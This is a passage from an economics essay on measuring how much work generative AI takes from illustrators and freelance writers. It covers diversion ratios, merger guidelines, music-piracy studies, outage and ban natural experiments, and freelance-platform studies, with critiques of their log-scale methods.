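However, the MaritzCX question can't measure diversion to the outside option, because a buyer who "had to" choose a different car can't answer "none". Art directors should therefore be asked something like "What would you have done for this article if no illustrator had been available?", with "no picture" as one of the possible answers. People may still be wrong about what they would have done, or may not want to admit that they would have used AI.

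Records of lost customers show where they actually went. Some companies log who won each contract they bid for, and phone companies keep records of customers who move their number to another network. The US telecoms regulator had such records for switching between Sprint and T-Mobile. But these records don't show why customers left, and someone who changed network after moving house might not make the same choice after a price rise. Freelancers' records are worse, since an illustrator may notice only that a magazine has stopped calling.

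When a product is out of stock, everyone who wanted it has to do something else, so sales of the alternatives reveal second choices without a survey. Conlon and Mortimer point to similar research on patients whose hospitals closed after natural disasters. An illustrator's parental leave could work the same way, but it would mainly show which other illustrators the clients like. Measuring diversion from human illustration as a whole would require all illustrators to be unavailable at once. Some clients will also wait out a short absence instead of choosing an alternative.

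The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment. Online retailers often show different products to randomly chosen visitors, so the visitors who see each selection should have the same tastes on average. Conlon and Mortimer say that merger investigations rarely use these tests. A freelance platform could hide its illustrators from some visitors and see what they buy instead. However, the platform would see only purchases on its own site, so it couldn't distinguish a visitor who left to use Midjourney from one who gave up on having a picture.

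No single source is good enough to establish the diversion ratio in the market for illustration. Conlon and Mortimer recommend combining sources, for example by using survey answers to constrain a demand model. That seems right to me, especially for the outside option, because sales data alone provide so little information about it.

### Why market shares assume the answer

With no data on switching, antitrust practitioners have long assumed that buyers who leave a product spread themselves over the others in proportion to market share:

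diversion ratio from j to k = (share of k) ÷ (1 − share of j)

Suppose magazines have 10,000 spaces for pictures each month. They fill 1,000 with commissions, 2,000 with AI pictures and 5,000 with stock photos, and leave 2,000 empty. Commissions have a 10% share and AI pictures 20%, so if we assume diversion is proportional to share, the estimated diversion from commissions to AI is 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 22%. The estimate is 56% for stock and 22% for no picture. But when we followed the guild's clients after the fee increase, 60% went to AI and 25% to stock, the reverse of the estimated order.

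It also makes the result depend on how we define the market. Suppose we include every picture that anyone in Britain generated that month, even those for birthday invitations, and the total is 100,000 instead of 2,000. Diversion to AI becomes 100,000 ÷ 107,000, or 93%, although no art director has changed their mind.

The plain logit model gives the same formula. It assumes that every buyer has the same average liking for each option, plus some random variation. Each option's share is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the options. If we remove j, the total shrinks and every other share grows by the same proportion, from s to s ÷ (1 − share of j). Dividing k's gain by j's old share gives the formula above. A small price rise gives the same ratio, because buyers' sensitivity to price changes j's loss and k's gain by the same factor and cancels out. The diversion ratio in this model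 therefore depends only on the shares, however carefully we estimate price sensitivity.

The formula gives k's share among people who didn't choose j. Using it for diversion assumes that clients who commission illustrators are otherwise like everyone else. That seems especially unlikely with AI pictures, because many of their users never considered paying for a picture.

In the car data, the plain logit model estimated diversion to the outside option at 89%, mainly because most households don't buy a new car in any given year. The fuller model estimated about 20%. For typical diversion to the closest rival, the logit estimate was 0.5% and the fuller model's was 4.5%. But the two models identified the same closest rival about 96% of the time, so market shares were a decent guide to the ranking of rivals in the car data. In the cereal data, the models agreed 64% of the time.

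A simple improvement is a nested logit model that puts all the cars in one group, so that people who leave one car are more likely to buy another. Its estimate of outside diversion was 19.7%, very close to the fuller model's, but it still underestimated switching to the closest rival. To use this model for pictures, we would first have to decide whether AI pictures belong in the same group as commissioned ones, which is much of what we wanted to find out.

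### Upward pricing pressure

In merger cases, economists often combine diversion with profit margins to calculate upward pricing pressure. If the owner of j buys k, then

upward pricing pressure on j = (diversion ratio from j to k) × (price of k − marginal cost of k) − (saving in j's marginal cost)

Suppose two illustration agencies merge. If the first raises its fees, 30% of the clients it loses go to the second, which makes £120 on each commission. The common owner therefore gets back an average of £36 for every client the first agency loses, which affects the first agency's pricing in the same way as a £36 increase in its costs. If the merger also saves £10 per commission, the net upward pressure on the fee is £26, so the owner still has a reason to raise it. The fee could rise by more or less than £26, because firms don't always pass on the exact amount of a cost increase.

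The formula has no direct use without a merger. An independent illustrator earns nothing when a client moves to Midjourney, so there is no recovered profit to put into the formula, and the pressure would be zero even if every client had left for AI. The diversion ratio itself is still useful. The margin is too, but for calculating how much income a lost job cost rather than for predicting a price.

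### What the current merger guidelines say

The US agencies still use the merger guidelines they issued in 2023, according to MLex's *US FTC, DOJ will continue to use 2023 merger guidelines in investigations*. The law firm Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) confirms that the Trump administration kept them, but says it is unclear whether officials will rely on all the theories in them.

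*Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, a section of the Department of Justice's guidelines, defines the diversion ratio by what happens to lost sales after "a change in terms", such as a price increase. It also says that two firms may compete strongly even if more customers would switch to somebody else. On that view, AI could be an important rival to illustrators even if stock libraries took more of their clients.

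The agencies will look at customer surveys, switching data and records of won and lost sales as evidence. Where buyers and sellers negotiate, as they often do over commissions, the agencies may use the second-choice version of diversion, which is calculated from what customers would do if one firm were unavailable. They add that similar tools may help to analyse competition between employers for workers, but this is the labour antitrust described earlier, which does not cover replacing workers with software.

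In Britain, a footnote in the CMA's *Merger assessment guidelines* (2021) defines the diversion ratio as the proportion of sales that would go to a rival as customers' second choice if the price rose. This definition still applies because the revision of 3 September 2026 changed only the section on efficiencies, according to the CMA's *Merger assessment guidelines* (2026) web page. The definition combines two things that Conlon and Mortimer separate, diversion after a price rise and customers' second choices. These can differ because the customers who leave over a price rise may have different second choices from the rest.

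Neither country's guidelines set a diversion ratio above which a merger is unlawful. The consultancy AlixPartners notes that the CMA has used diversion ratios and a version of upward pricing pressure, among other measures, in mergers between local businesses, and that the thresholds differ from case to case. Conlon and Mortimer say that 20% of customers switching would imply close substitutes, but they don't want a fixed cut-off either.

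Britain's CMA also says in its guidelines that a firm "using a new technology or business model" may be a close competitor even if its product is quite different. An image generator could fit that description, however a judge applying the *Brown Shoe* list might weigh the difference between studios and data centres.

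## Adapting the measure to a new and nearly free rival

Merger investigators ask where a firm's current customers would go if its price rose. Asking this about illustrators in 2026 would leave out the clients who have already switched to AI, because they no longer pay a fee that could rise. To measure how much AI's arrival has harmed illustrators, a researcher has to start with the AI pictures and ask what their users would have done if image generators did not exist.

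### From AI pictures to lost commissions

Take all the AI pictures that people used in a month, and sort them by what each user would have done without AI. Some users would have paid an illustrator. Others would have licensed a stock photo, drawn something themselves or gone without. The displacement rate is the first group's share of the total, so

human jobs lost = AI outputs × displacement rate

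Suppose, with invented numbers, that illustrators would sell 200 commissions a month in a world without generators, and that people now use 10,000 AI pictures a month:

| What the user would have done without AI | AI pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gone without a picture | 9,300 | 93% |
| Used a stock photo or an old picture | 600 | 6% |
| Commissioned an illustrator | 100 | 1% |

Illustrators have lost 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 commissions, half their trade. The 9,300 pictures in the first row are market expansion. The 600 in the second row cost stock libraries and photographers some licence fees but replaced no new work. An AI company could therefore truthfully say that 99% of its pictures replaced no commission, even though illustrators had lost half their work.

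The two statements are compatible because they divide the same 100 commissions by different totals:

share of trade lost = displacement rate × (AI outputs ÷ commissions without AI) = 0.01 × (10,000 ÷ 200) = 50%

A low or falling displacement rate is not evidence that illustrators are safe. In this example, illustrators had only 200 commissions to lose and there are 10,000 AI pictures, so the rate can't exceed 2%, and each percentage point represents half of the old trade. At a rate of 1%, illustrators lose 100 commissions. If people then make another 90,000 AI pictures for birthday invitations without displacing any more commissions, the rate falls to 0.1%, but the loss is still 100.

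As with the diversion ratio, only printed pictures count as outputs, not drafts. The formula leaves out any new work that AI creates for illustrators, such as redrawing AI pictures. The 200 has to be what illustrators would have sold this month without AI, so it should reflect any budget cuts that would have happened anyway.

### Asking the people who made the pictures

A survey could ask users what they would have done instead. It should sample pictures rather than people, since someone who made 500 pictures matters more to the total than someone who made one.

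Such a survey is imprecise because so few pictures replace a commission. If the true rate is 1%, a survey about 1,000 randomly chosen pictures would find about ten that did. That result is consistent with true rates from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, or with losses from about 50 to about 180 of the 200 commissions. Small reporting errors distort the estimate even more. Users lose nothing by saying they would have paid an illustrator £200, and if just one in a hundred of the other 990 says so wrongly, the estimate doubles to 2%, which would imply that AI had replaced all 200 commissions.

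Researchers could weed out some of these answers by asking users whether they had ever hired an illustrator and how much they paid. They could also compare the estimate with the size of the trade. A rate of 5%, for example, would mean 500 lost commissions in a market that never had more than 200, so it must be too high.

### Music piracy as a precedent

Economists argued over a very similar number twenty years ago, when record companies blamed file sharing for falling CD sales. They wanted to know how many sales each download displaced. A simple comparison of people who download a lot with people who don't is no help, because music lovers do more of both downloading and buying. (Magazines that publish many pictures probably also use more AI and commission more illustrators.)

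Rob and Waldfogel (2004), in *Piracy on the High C's*, surveyed American college students in 2003 about the albums they had bought and downloaded. To separate the effect of downloading from that of enthusiasm for music, they used differences in access to broadband, which makes downloading easier but presumably doesn't change anyone's taste. They found that each downloaded album reduced purchases by about 0.2, "although possibly much more". At 0.2, four out of five downloads expanded the market rather than replacing a purchase. They estimated that downloading still cut spending on hit albums among University of Pennsylvania undergraduates from $126 to $100 per student, while making each student better off by the equivalent of $70.

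Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf instead compared record sales with file-sharing server logs from the last four months of 2002. Harvard Magazine reported that, in an early version of their study, even the model with the largest losses implied only one lost CD for every 5,000 songs downloaded. If an album has a dozen songs, that is about one lost sale per 400 albums downloaded, compared with Rob and Waldfogel's one in five. In the illustration example, Rob and Waldfogel's rate would mean 100 lost commissions, and Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's would mean one or two.

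Part of the gap may come from the samples, since students with fast connections were not typical record buyers. The methods differed too. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf used German school holidays as a source of variation, reasoning that German teenagers with free time would share more files that Americans could download. Critics replied that the extra files made up less than 0.2% of those available to Americans, too few to have a measurable effect. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, acknowledged that the effect of file sharing "remains in dispute".

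Neither estimate is a good guide to the displacement rate for AI pictures. A researcher knows which purchase a downloaded album might have replaced, because the same album is on sale, but can't match an AI picture to a particular commission. A download can also lead a listener to buy the band's next record, while a client is much less likely to discover an illustrator through an AI picture.

### Measuring diversion between free apps

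Social media apps are a purer case of the problem because users pay nothing. In *FTC v. Meta*, the Federal Trade Commission argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market it said excluded TikTok and YouTube. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), largely because of evidence about where people went when an app became costly to use or stopped working.

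Meta's expert John List ran the experiment that the judge found most persuasive. He tracked 6,000 people's phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and paid everyone else a fixed weekly amount. The first group cut its use by about two-thirds. People avoiding Facebook spent the largest share of the freed time on YouTube, followed by Instagram and TikTok, not counting web browsers.

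YouTube might have gained the largest share of the freed time only because people already spent so much time there. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone time. On this index Instagram scored 4, TikTok 2.7 and YouTube 2.1. The adjustment helps identify unusually close substitutes for Facebook, but it would be a mistake to use it when counting lost jobs. Suppose commissioned pictures used to fill 1% of a magazine's picture spaces and, without AI, would fill 4% of the spaces that AI pictures fill now. The index would be 4, but the displacement rate would be the unadjusted 4%.

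A researcher could run a version of this experiment by paying randomly chosen magazines £5 for each AI picture they give up and recording what they print instead. The payment would have to be the same whatever they printed.

The court also considered what happened when TikTok became unavailable, which is closer to the illustrators' case because TikTok was the newcomer and Meta's apps were the incumbents. After India banned TikTok in 2020, List compared Indian usage with a synthetic control, a weighted average of usage in other countries that had matched India's before the ban. After two weeks, Indians were spending over 20% more time on Facebook. After nine months, they were spending over 60% more, while the control had not changed. Time on Instagram rose by 150%, against about 25% in the control. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans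 used Instagram 58% or 72% more than usual, depending on the measurement, and Facebook 10% or 12% more.

These percentages are gains relative to the incumbent's own usage. A diversion ratio would be the extra minutes on Instagram divided by the minutes TikTok lost. The two measures can differ greatly when the newcomer is much bigger than the incumbent. If generators vanished from the invented market, commissions would double from 100 to 200, a 100% gain, even though the displacement rate is 1%.

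The judge conceded that none of this tested a small price rise, that the outages and payments were temporary, and that India is a different market. The lack of a price test hardly matters for illustrators, because the harm they complain of came from an entirely new product, not from a 5% change in a product's price.

### The day Meta's apps went down

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all stopped working for about six hours on 4 October 2021. According to Meta's analysis, which the court cites, TikTok received the largest share of the increase in time on other apps, followed by YouTube. These shares don't count people who put down their phones instead of switching to another app.

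Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, includes that outside option. In a chapter written with Dominik Rehse, Valet followed the devices of about 11,900 people in the United States and 2,400 in Spain, and compared the outage with the same hours in the four weeks before and the week after. The result is a diversion ratio in minutes, or how much time another service gained for each minute that Meta lost:

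| Change per minute of Meta use lost | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Other social media | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Other messaging | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Total time on the device | −1.32 | −0.37 |

In the United States, other social media gained only about four seconds for each minute that Meta lost. Total device time fell by more than Meta time. Valet suggests this is because Meta's notifications normally draw people to their phones, where they open other apps, and because some people use a Facebook login for other services. YouTube use also fell, so YouTube behaved like a complement, although the court counts it among Facebook's closest substitutes.

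Something similar could happen with illustrators. If a magazine's image generator went down for a day, an editor might postpone a whole feature, including the one picture the magazine had planned to commission. Commissions would drop during the outage even if AI was taking work from illustrators over a year.

### ChatGPT outages and the Italian ban

ChatGPT has also had outages, and Italy's data protection authority banned it on 31 March 2023, with access returning on 28 April. Several economists have used these events:

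| Study | Event | Change when ChatGPT was unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Eight major outages, February to August 2023 | Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Italian ban | Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% for two business days, then recovered |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Italian ban | Shares in firms more exposed to AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms |

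In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) take the fall in trading as a sign that investors were using ChatGPT to trade. The 6% figure comes from a summary by SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked at the stock market.

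The three studies show that people relied on ChatGPT, but they don't measure displacement, which would require knowing whether anyone hired a human when it was unavailable. No outage or ban study seems to have measured this. An outage of a few hours would be a poor test anyway, because a commission takes days to arrange and an editor can just wait for the generator to come back.

Italy's four weeks were long enough for some clients to hire a copywriter. A study could compare Italian-language writing jobs on a freelance platform with Spanish-language ones, before and during the ban. It would also need to know how far AI use fell, since Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians turned to tools for getting around the ban. The rate would then be

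displacement rate = (human jobs gained) ÷ (AI outputs lost)

If a ban cut AI pictures from 10,000 to 4,000 and commissions rose from 100 to 130, the rate would be 30 ÷ 6,000 = 0.5%. Assuming that all 10,000 had disappeared would give 0.3%. Even the correct figure describes only the AI use that stopped. People who evaded the ban may have needed the pictures more and might have been more likely to pay for them.

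### Hiding AI answers from some users

An experiment can avoid the problem of evasion by removing the AI for people chosen at random. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with the AI summaries that Google shows above some search results. About 1,000 Americans used a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, it deleted each summary and moved the other results up, so the page looked normal. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third used Google's conversational AI Mode, though many in that group dropped out.

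On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked through to 0.38 ordinary websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't see it. In the terms of the illustration example, the displacement rate is therefore 23 visits per 100 summaries, and the websites lost 0.23 ÷ 0.61 = 38% of the visits they would have had. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the summaries caused the difference. The groups also made about the same number of searches, so more searching did not make up for the lost clicks. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the loss at 39.8%.

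This may be the closest thing to a measured displacement rate for generative AI, but it measures website visits rather than jobs. A website that loses visitors loses some advertising income, and may or may not commission fewer articles as a result.

Using the same design for illustration would require many more people, because commissions are much rarer than clicks. If a company hid its image generator from 400 people who each wanted one picture, a 1% displacement rate would produce about four extra commissions, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Illustrators would also have plenty of time to take on the extra work from such a small group. If everyone lost access at once, good illustrators would soon be fully booked and might raise their fees, so a smaller share of clients would end up with a commission.

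### Clients who no longer know an illustrator

During the Meta outage, nearly all the switching came from people who already used an alternative, evidently because an afternoon is too short to learn a new app and persuade friends to join it. Among Americans who had used another social media service in the previous four weeks, such services gained 0.078 minutes for each minute of Meta lost, compared with 0.005 among those who had not. In Spain the figures were 0.135 and 0.001.

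An art director who has used a generator for three years may be like the second group. The illustrators in the address book have moved or changed careers, the magazine has cut its budget for pictures, and nobody remembers how to write a brief. Suppose this is true of 70 of the 100 clients who left illustrators. If generators failed for a week, at most 30 would commission a picture, so a researcher would estimate a displacement rate of at most 0.3%, even though illustrators had lost 100 commissions a month because of AI.

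The social media evidence suggests that this problem is serious. Americans used the other major services less than normal in the first three hours of the outage, and more than normal only in the next three. India's TikTok ban had about three times as large an effect on Facebook after nine months as after two weeks, although by then Meta had also had time to improve its apps for former TikTok users.

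A short interruption can have lasting effects. Four weeks after the outage, Meta's share of device time had fallen by about 3.9 percentage points more among its heaviest users than among its lightest, in both countries. Valet can't entirely separate this from the effect of testimony by Frances Haugen, a former employee who criticised Meta before the US Senate the day after the outage. But if six hours without Facebook can change habits for a month, a researcher who surveys art directors after a long AI outage may find that some have gone back to illustrators for good because of the outage.

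### Launches that reach some places first

A study of a launch avoids the address-book problem because it follows clients as they leave rather than trying to bring them back. It works best when the product reaches some places before others. Google's AI summaries, for example, reached English-language searches in the United States when they presumably had little effect on other languages. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared Wikipedia articles in English with the same articles in other languages and estimated that the summaries reduced page views by about 15%.

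When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI did not offer it in countries such as Russia and China. HUN-REN KRTK's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Knowledge Sharing* (2024) summarises a study that used this difference in access to examine Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Activity there fell by 25% relative to mathematics forums and to similar sites where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

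The effect doesn't seem to be general. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts in Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly rose by 5.1% relative to comparison communities. The margin of error ranged from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 14.5%, so a loss as large as Stack Overflow's is very unlikely. Programmers may have had more to gain from ChatGPT than people who want an answer from someone with the same problem.

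These studies measure the share of human activity that disappeared, which is what the people harmed care about most. Calculating a displacement rate would require dividing the number of missing questions by the number people asked ChatGPT instead, which only OpenAI knows. The comparison would also be harder for illustration. British illustrators who lost clients at home could look for work in Germany and so spread the harm to the comparison group, as the illustrators on Pixiv may have done.

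## Freelance platforms: jobs, postings and earnings after generative AI

Freelance platforms record paid jobs, so their data are more relevant to the complaints of writers and illustrators than data from Stack Overflow, where nobody lost a fee when activity fell. According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, freelance platforms may also show the effects of AI earlier than ordinary employment statistics, because employment contracts are slow to adjust.

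### Four studies of ChatGPT's first year

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms. They compared those who offer writing, editing and proofreading with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. They ran a similar comparison for design and image work before and after the release of DALL-E 2 in April 2022.

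In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted job postings on a leading global platform instead of following freelancers. They used 1.4 million posts, starting in July 2021, to compare writing and coding jobs with jobs that need manual skills.

In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied activity from September 2021 onward on a platform with over 70 million registered users. They sorted its jobs into 1,082 submarkets by the skills clients requested. They classed 917 of these as exposed to language models, using a published index of each occupation's exposure, and used the other 165 for comparison.

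Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, followed freelancers in 13 markets from May 2022 and compared them all with freelancers in construction design, a field ChatGPT had barely affected.

| Study | Work studied | Data end | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Writing | April 2023 | Jobs per freelancer −2.0%, earnings −5.2% |
| Hui and colleagues | Design and images | April 2023 | Jobs per freelancer −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
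| Demirci and colleagues | Writing and coding; images | July 2023 | Postings −21% for writing and coding, −17% for images |
| Liu and colleagues | Exposed submarkets, without images | August 2023 | Postings −22.1%, completed jobs −10.2%, money paid −31.5% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Translation | October 2023 | Jobs per freelancer −9.0%, earnings −29.7% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Web development | October 2023 | Jobs per freelancer +6.4%, earnings +66.5% |

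A good part of the gap between these figures comes from how the researchers calculated the percentages, though some of it is real. A writer who overlooks this could conclude that AI removed one job in fifty, or more than one in five.

### Why the 2% is probably too low

In a typical month, most freelancers on Upwork start no jobs, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Researchers therefore often take the logarithm of each freelancer's jobs plus one, or use the inverse hyperbolic sine, a similar function that also works at zero. They then read a change of 0.02 in the result as 2%, which is roughly right for someone with many jobs a month but badly wrong for someone with one or none.

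Suppose 120 out of 1,000 writers get one job each in a month, and ChatGPT reduces that to 108, a 10% fall in jobs. A writer who goes from one job to none drops by 0.88 on the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, so the average over all 1,000 writers falls by 12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000 = 0.011, which looks like a fall of about 1%.

Something similar seems to have happened with the 2% figure. Hui and colleagues also report that a writer's chance of starting any job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they put at about 10% of its usual level. Writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply that total jobs fell by about 1 − (0.90 × 0.953) = 14%. This estimate is rough, because the writers who found work after ChatGPT were not exactly the same people as before. If we instead compare the 1.2 points with the whole sample's average of 18%, the total fall is 11%. Either figure is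 much closer to the fall in postings than 2% is.

The choice of scale matters even more for earnings, because the result depends on the currency unit. A freelancer who goes from earning nothing to earning $500 moves up by 6.2 on the log scale if the researcher records dollars, and by 10.8 if the researcher records cents. The 66.5% gain for web developers may be largely due to this effect. If nine more developers in every hundred had landed a single $300 job each month, and nothing else had changed, the method would have shown about 6% more jobs and 67% higher earnings. So it would be a mistake to use these earnings percentages directly to calculate lost income.

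Liu and colleagues study submarkets, which have fewer zeros than individual freelancers, so the problem is smaller for them. But they treat log changes as percentages, which slightly exaggerates large falls. The correct conversion gives a fall of 19.8% rather than 22.1% in postings, and 27.0% rather than 31.5% in money paid.

### Lost postings and lost jobs

A client who posts a job may never hire anyone. Before ChatGPT, the average exposed submarket in Liu and colleagues' data had about 47 postings a month but only six completed jobs. Based on the published percentage declines, each submarket then lost an average of about ten postings and two-thirds of one completed job a month, or roughly 9,600 postings and 600 completed jobs a month across all 917 exposed submarkets.

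The log scale again understates the fall in completed jobs. In a submarket with three completed jobs a month, the true fall would be about 13% instead of 10%. A wide gap remains, perhaps because many of the missing clients were only finding out what a job would cost.

The displacement rate should therefore be based on the 600, since using the 9,600 postings would make it about sixteen times too high. A study that reports only postings can still show that demand fell, but estimating lost jobs also requires knowing how many of the missing postings would have led to a hire.

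Completed jobs sometimes fall more. Qiao and colleagues found that the total number of completed jobs in professional and business writing fell by about 24%, but their figure for the fall in jobs per freelancer in that market was only 7.6%. The log scale probably explains part of this difference. The drop in the total also includes jobs that would have gone to newcomers, whom a study of established freelancers leaves out.

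Cheap jobs seem to have disappeared fastest. Postings fell by 29.5% in Liu and colleagues' low-budget submarkets and by 18.5% in the high-budget ones. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid. Average pay can rise in this way without anyone getting a raise. Suppose clients buy 60 short texts at £50 and 40 long ones at £200, and AI replaces 30 of the short ones. Freelancers lose 30% of their jobs and 14% of their income, while the average fee rises from £110 to £136 although no individual fee has changed.

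Liu and colleagues estimate that freelancers on the platform lost about $10.3 million a year. Converting properly from logs lowers the estimate to about $8.3 million. Both figures are less certain than they look because clients paid nothing in some submarkets in some months.

### Markets that gained, and whether they really did

Qiao and colleagues compared jobs in 13 freelance markets with jobs in construction design. Only translation, business writing, and language tutoring and interpretation lost jobs relative to that baseline. The other ten markets, including web development, contract law, data mining and marketing, gained jobs relative to it.

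To explain why the same technology could help some freelancers and hurt others, they use a model in which AI can do a fraction a of each job. Better AI reduces the freelancer's cost per job from c to (1 − a)c. It also reduces S(a), the most that any client would pay, because clients can do more of the work themselves. If n identical freelancers compete, each sells

q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) ÷ (b(n + 1))

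where b is how much the price falls with each extra job on offer. Suppose an improvement in AI saves translators £8 a job and takes £5 off what clients would pay. Translators sell more. If the next improvement also saves £8 but takes off £12, they sell less. The inflection point is where the two amounts are equal. In the model, clients' willingness to pay falls faster and faster as AI improves, so freelancers who have passed that point keep losing.

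Qiao and colleagues looked for evidence of this after the release of GPT-4, a stronger version, in March 2023. None of the three markets that had lost jobs after the first ChatGPT gained any after GPT-4. This is what the economic model predicts, but three markets are too few for a strong test. The researchers also can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of clients getting used to the older version.

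The gains are doubtful. Photographers gained the most, with about 24% more jobs. ChatGPT can help a photographer write emails, but it is hard to see how that could bring in so much work. A more likely explanation is that construction designers, the comparison group, were losing work for other reasons, such as high interest rates, which made the other freelancers look better off than they were. If those reasons cut construction design jobs by 10%, the 6.4% gain for web developers would really be a loss of about 4%, and translators would have lost 18% instead of 9%. Translators and web developers did follow the same trend as construction designers before ChatGPT, but the data covered only six months of that period. Weighting the comparison freelancers differently shrank both the translators' loss and the developers' gain by about 40%.

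The other studies' findings are less favorable for programmers. Demirci and colleagues include coding in the group of work whose postings fell by 21%. Liu and colleagues found that postings fell about as much in programming submarkets as in other exposed ones, but bids per job rose by about 22% in programming, compared with 9% in the others, apparently because existing freelancers were moving into programming with ChatGPT's help. The inflection-point model doesn't account for this entry because it holds n fixed. If AI makes a trade easier to enter, each freelancer may end up with less work even while costs are falling.

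Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand fell 20–50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work grew. An average over writing and coding as a whole can hide the larger losses because it combines skills that lost half their demand with others that lost little.

### When displaced freelancers move into the comparison group

Like the illustrators on Pixiv, writers who lose work to AI may move into the comparison group's field. Suppose writers and comparison freelancers each do 200 jobs a month. AI removes 60 writing jobs, and the writers who lost them win 20 of the comparison group's jobs. The true loss is 60 writing jobs, but the estimate depends on what the researcher counts:

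| What the researcher counts | Writers | Comparison group | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in each category, whoever does them | 200 → 140 | 200 → 200 | 60 |
| Each freelancer's jobs in their own field | 200 → 140 | 200 → 180 | 40 |
| All of each freelancer's jobs | 200 → 160 | 200 → 180 | 20 |

In the last row, the 20 jobs distort the result twice, because they make the writers look better off and the comparison group worse off. Hui and colleagues seem to count this way, which may be another reason their estimate is so low. Qiao and colleagues count jobs in each freelancer's own field, while the two studies of postings count them by category.

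Counting by category doesn't fully remove the problem. If displaced writers bid down fees in the comparison field, clients may post more jobs there, which would make the estimated loss of writing jobs too high.

It is difficult to tell how many freelancers moved into other kinds of work. In Qiao and colleagues' data, the average share of translators' jobs that were in translation fell by 5.7 percentage points. This could reflect moves into other work or just less work, because the researchers record the share as zero in any month when a translator takes no translation job. The moves into programming that Liu and colleagues found do not affect their main comparison, because they class all programming submarkets as exposed.

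Hui and colleagues argue that their estimate is a lower bound if ChatGPT also affected the comparison occupations, but less. But if ChatGPT brought more work to those occupations, as Qiao and colleagues believe it did for web developers, part of the measured loss for writers reflects a gain for workers in the comparison occupations.

### Whether the best freelancers were spared

Hui and colleagues found no sign that clients replaced mediocre freelancers with ChatGPT and kept the good ones. Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge appeared to lose more than other writers, though the researchers call the evidence that top freelancers were hit harder only suggestive. Qiao and colleagues estimated that translators with more past jobs than the median lost 13.6% of their jobs, compared with 4.3% for the rest.

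The log scale could produce this pattern even if beginners and experienced freelancers lost the same share of their work. Suppose AI takes a quarter of the jobs in each group. If a busy translator goes from four jobs a month to three, the method gives a fall of 20%. If 100 beginners go from 20 jobs in total to 15, with none doing more than one, the fall is only about 3%. So the studies are good evidence that experienced freelancers were hurt, but poor evidence that they were hurt more than beginners.

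Experienced freelancers seemed better able to switch to other kinds of work. In Liu and colleagues' data, the programming content of the jobs that top-rated freelancers bid for rose by 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for everyone else. Exposed freelancers who moved towards programming had no clear loss of earnings, while the earnings of those who didn't fell by about 21%. However, the researchers grouped people by what they did after ChatGPT was released, and those who switched might have done better even without switching.

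Some beginners may also lose out by never getting started, a harm that studies of established freelancers can't detect. The number of newly registered freelancers bidding in exposed submarkets fell by about 14% relative to other submarkets. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report weaker demand for novices on freelance platforms even in work that AI complements.

### Image work

The evidence on images is more mixed than the evidence on text. Demirci and colleagues' 17% fall in postings is the largest estimate. Liu and colleagues tested image work separately and found a fall of about 5% after ChatGPT's release. Their margin of error runs from an 11% fall to a 1% rise, so there may have been no change, but a 17% fall on their platform is unlikely. They conclude that image generators were not yet general or powerful enough to affect many jobs.

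Hui and colleagues report 2.1% fewer jobs for image freelancers, but this figure has the same problem with zeros as the one for writers. The chance of starting any job in a month fell by 1.4 percentage points, or about 6% of the sample average. The study's "after" period also includes months when DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list and Midjourney had not yet opened, which probably makes the estimate too small.

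Platforms categorize image work differently, and results for a category that includes logo design and photo retouching may differ from results for one that is mostly illustration. None of the three studies gives a separate figure for editorial illustration. An illustrator who gets commissions directly from magazines wouldn't appear in the data.

### Results from much weaker tools

All of these data end by October 2023. Hui and colleagues' data cover only about six weeks after GPT-4's release, and the image results come from the first publicly available generators.

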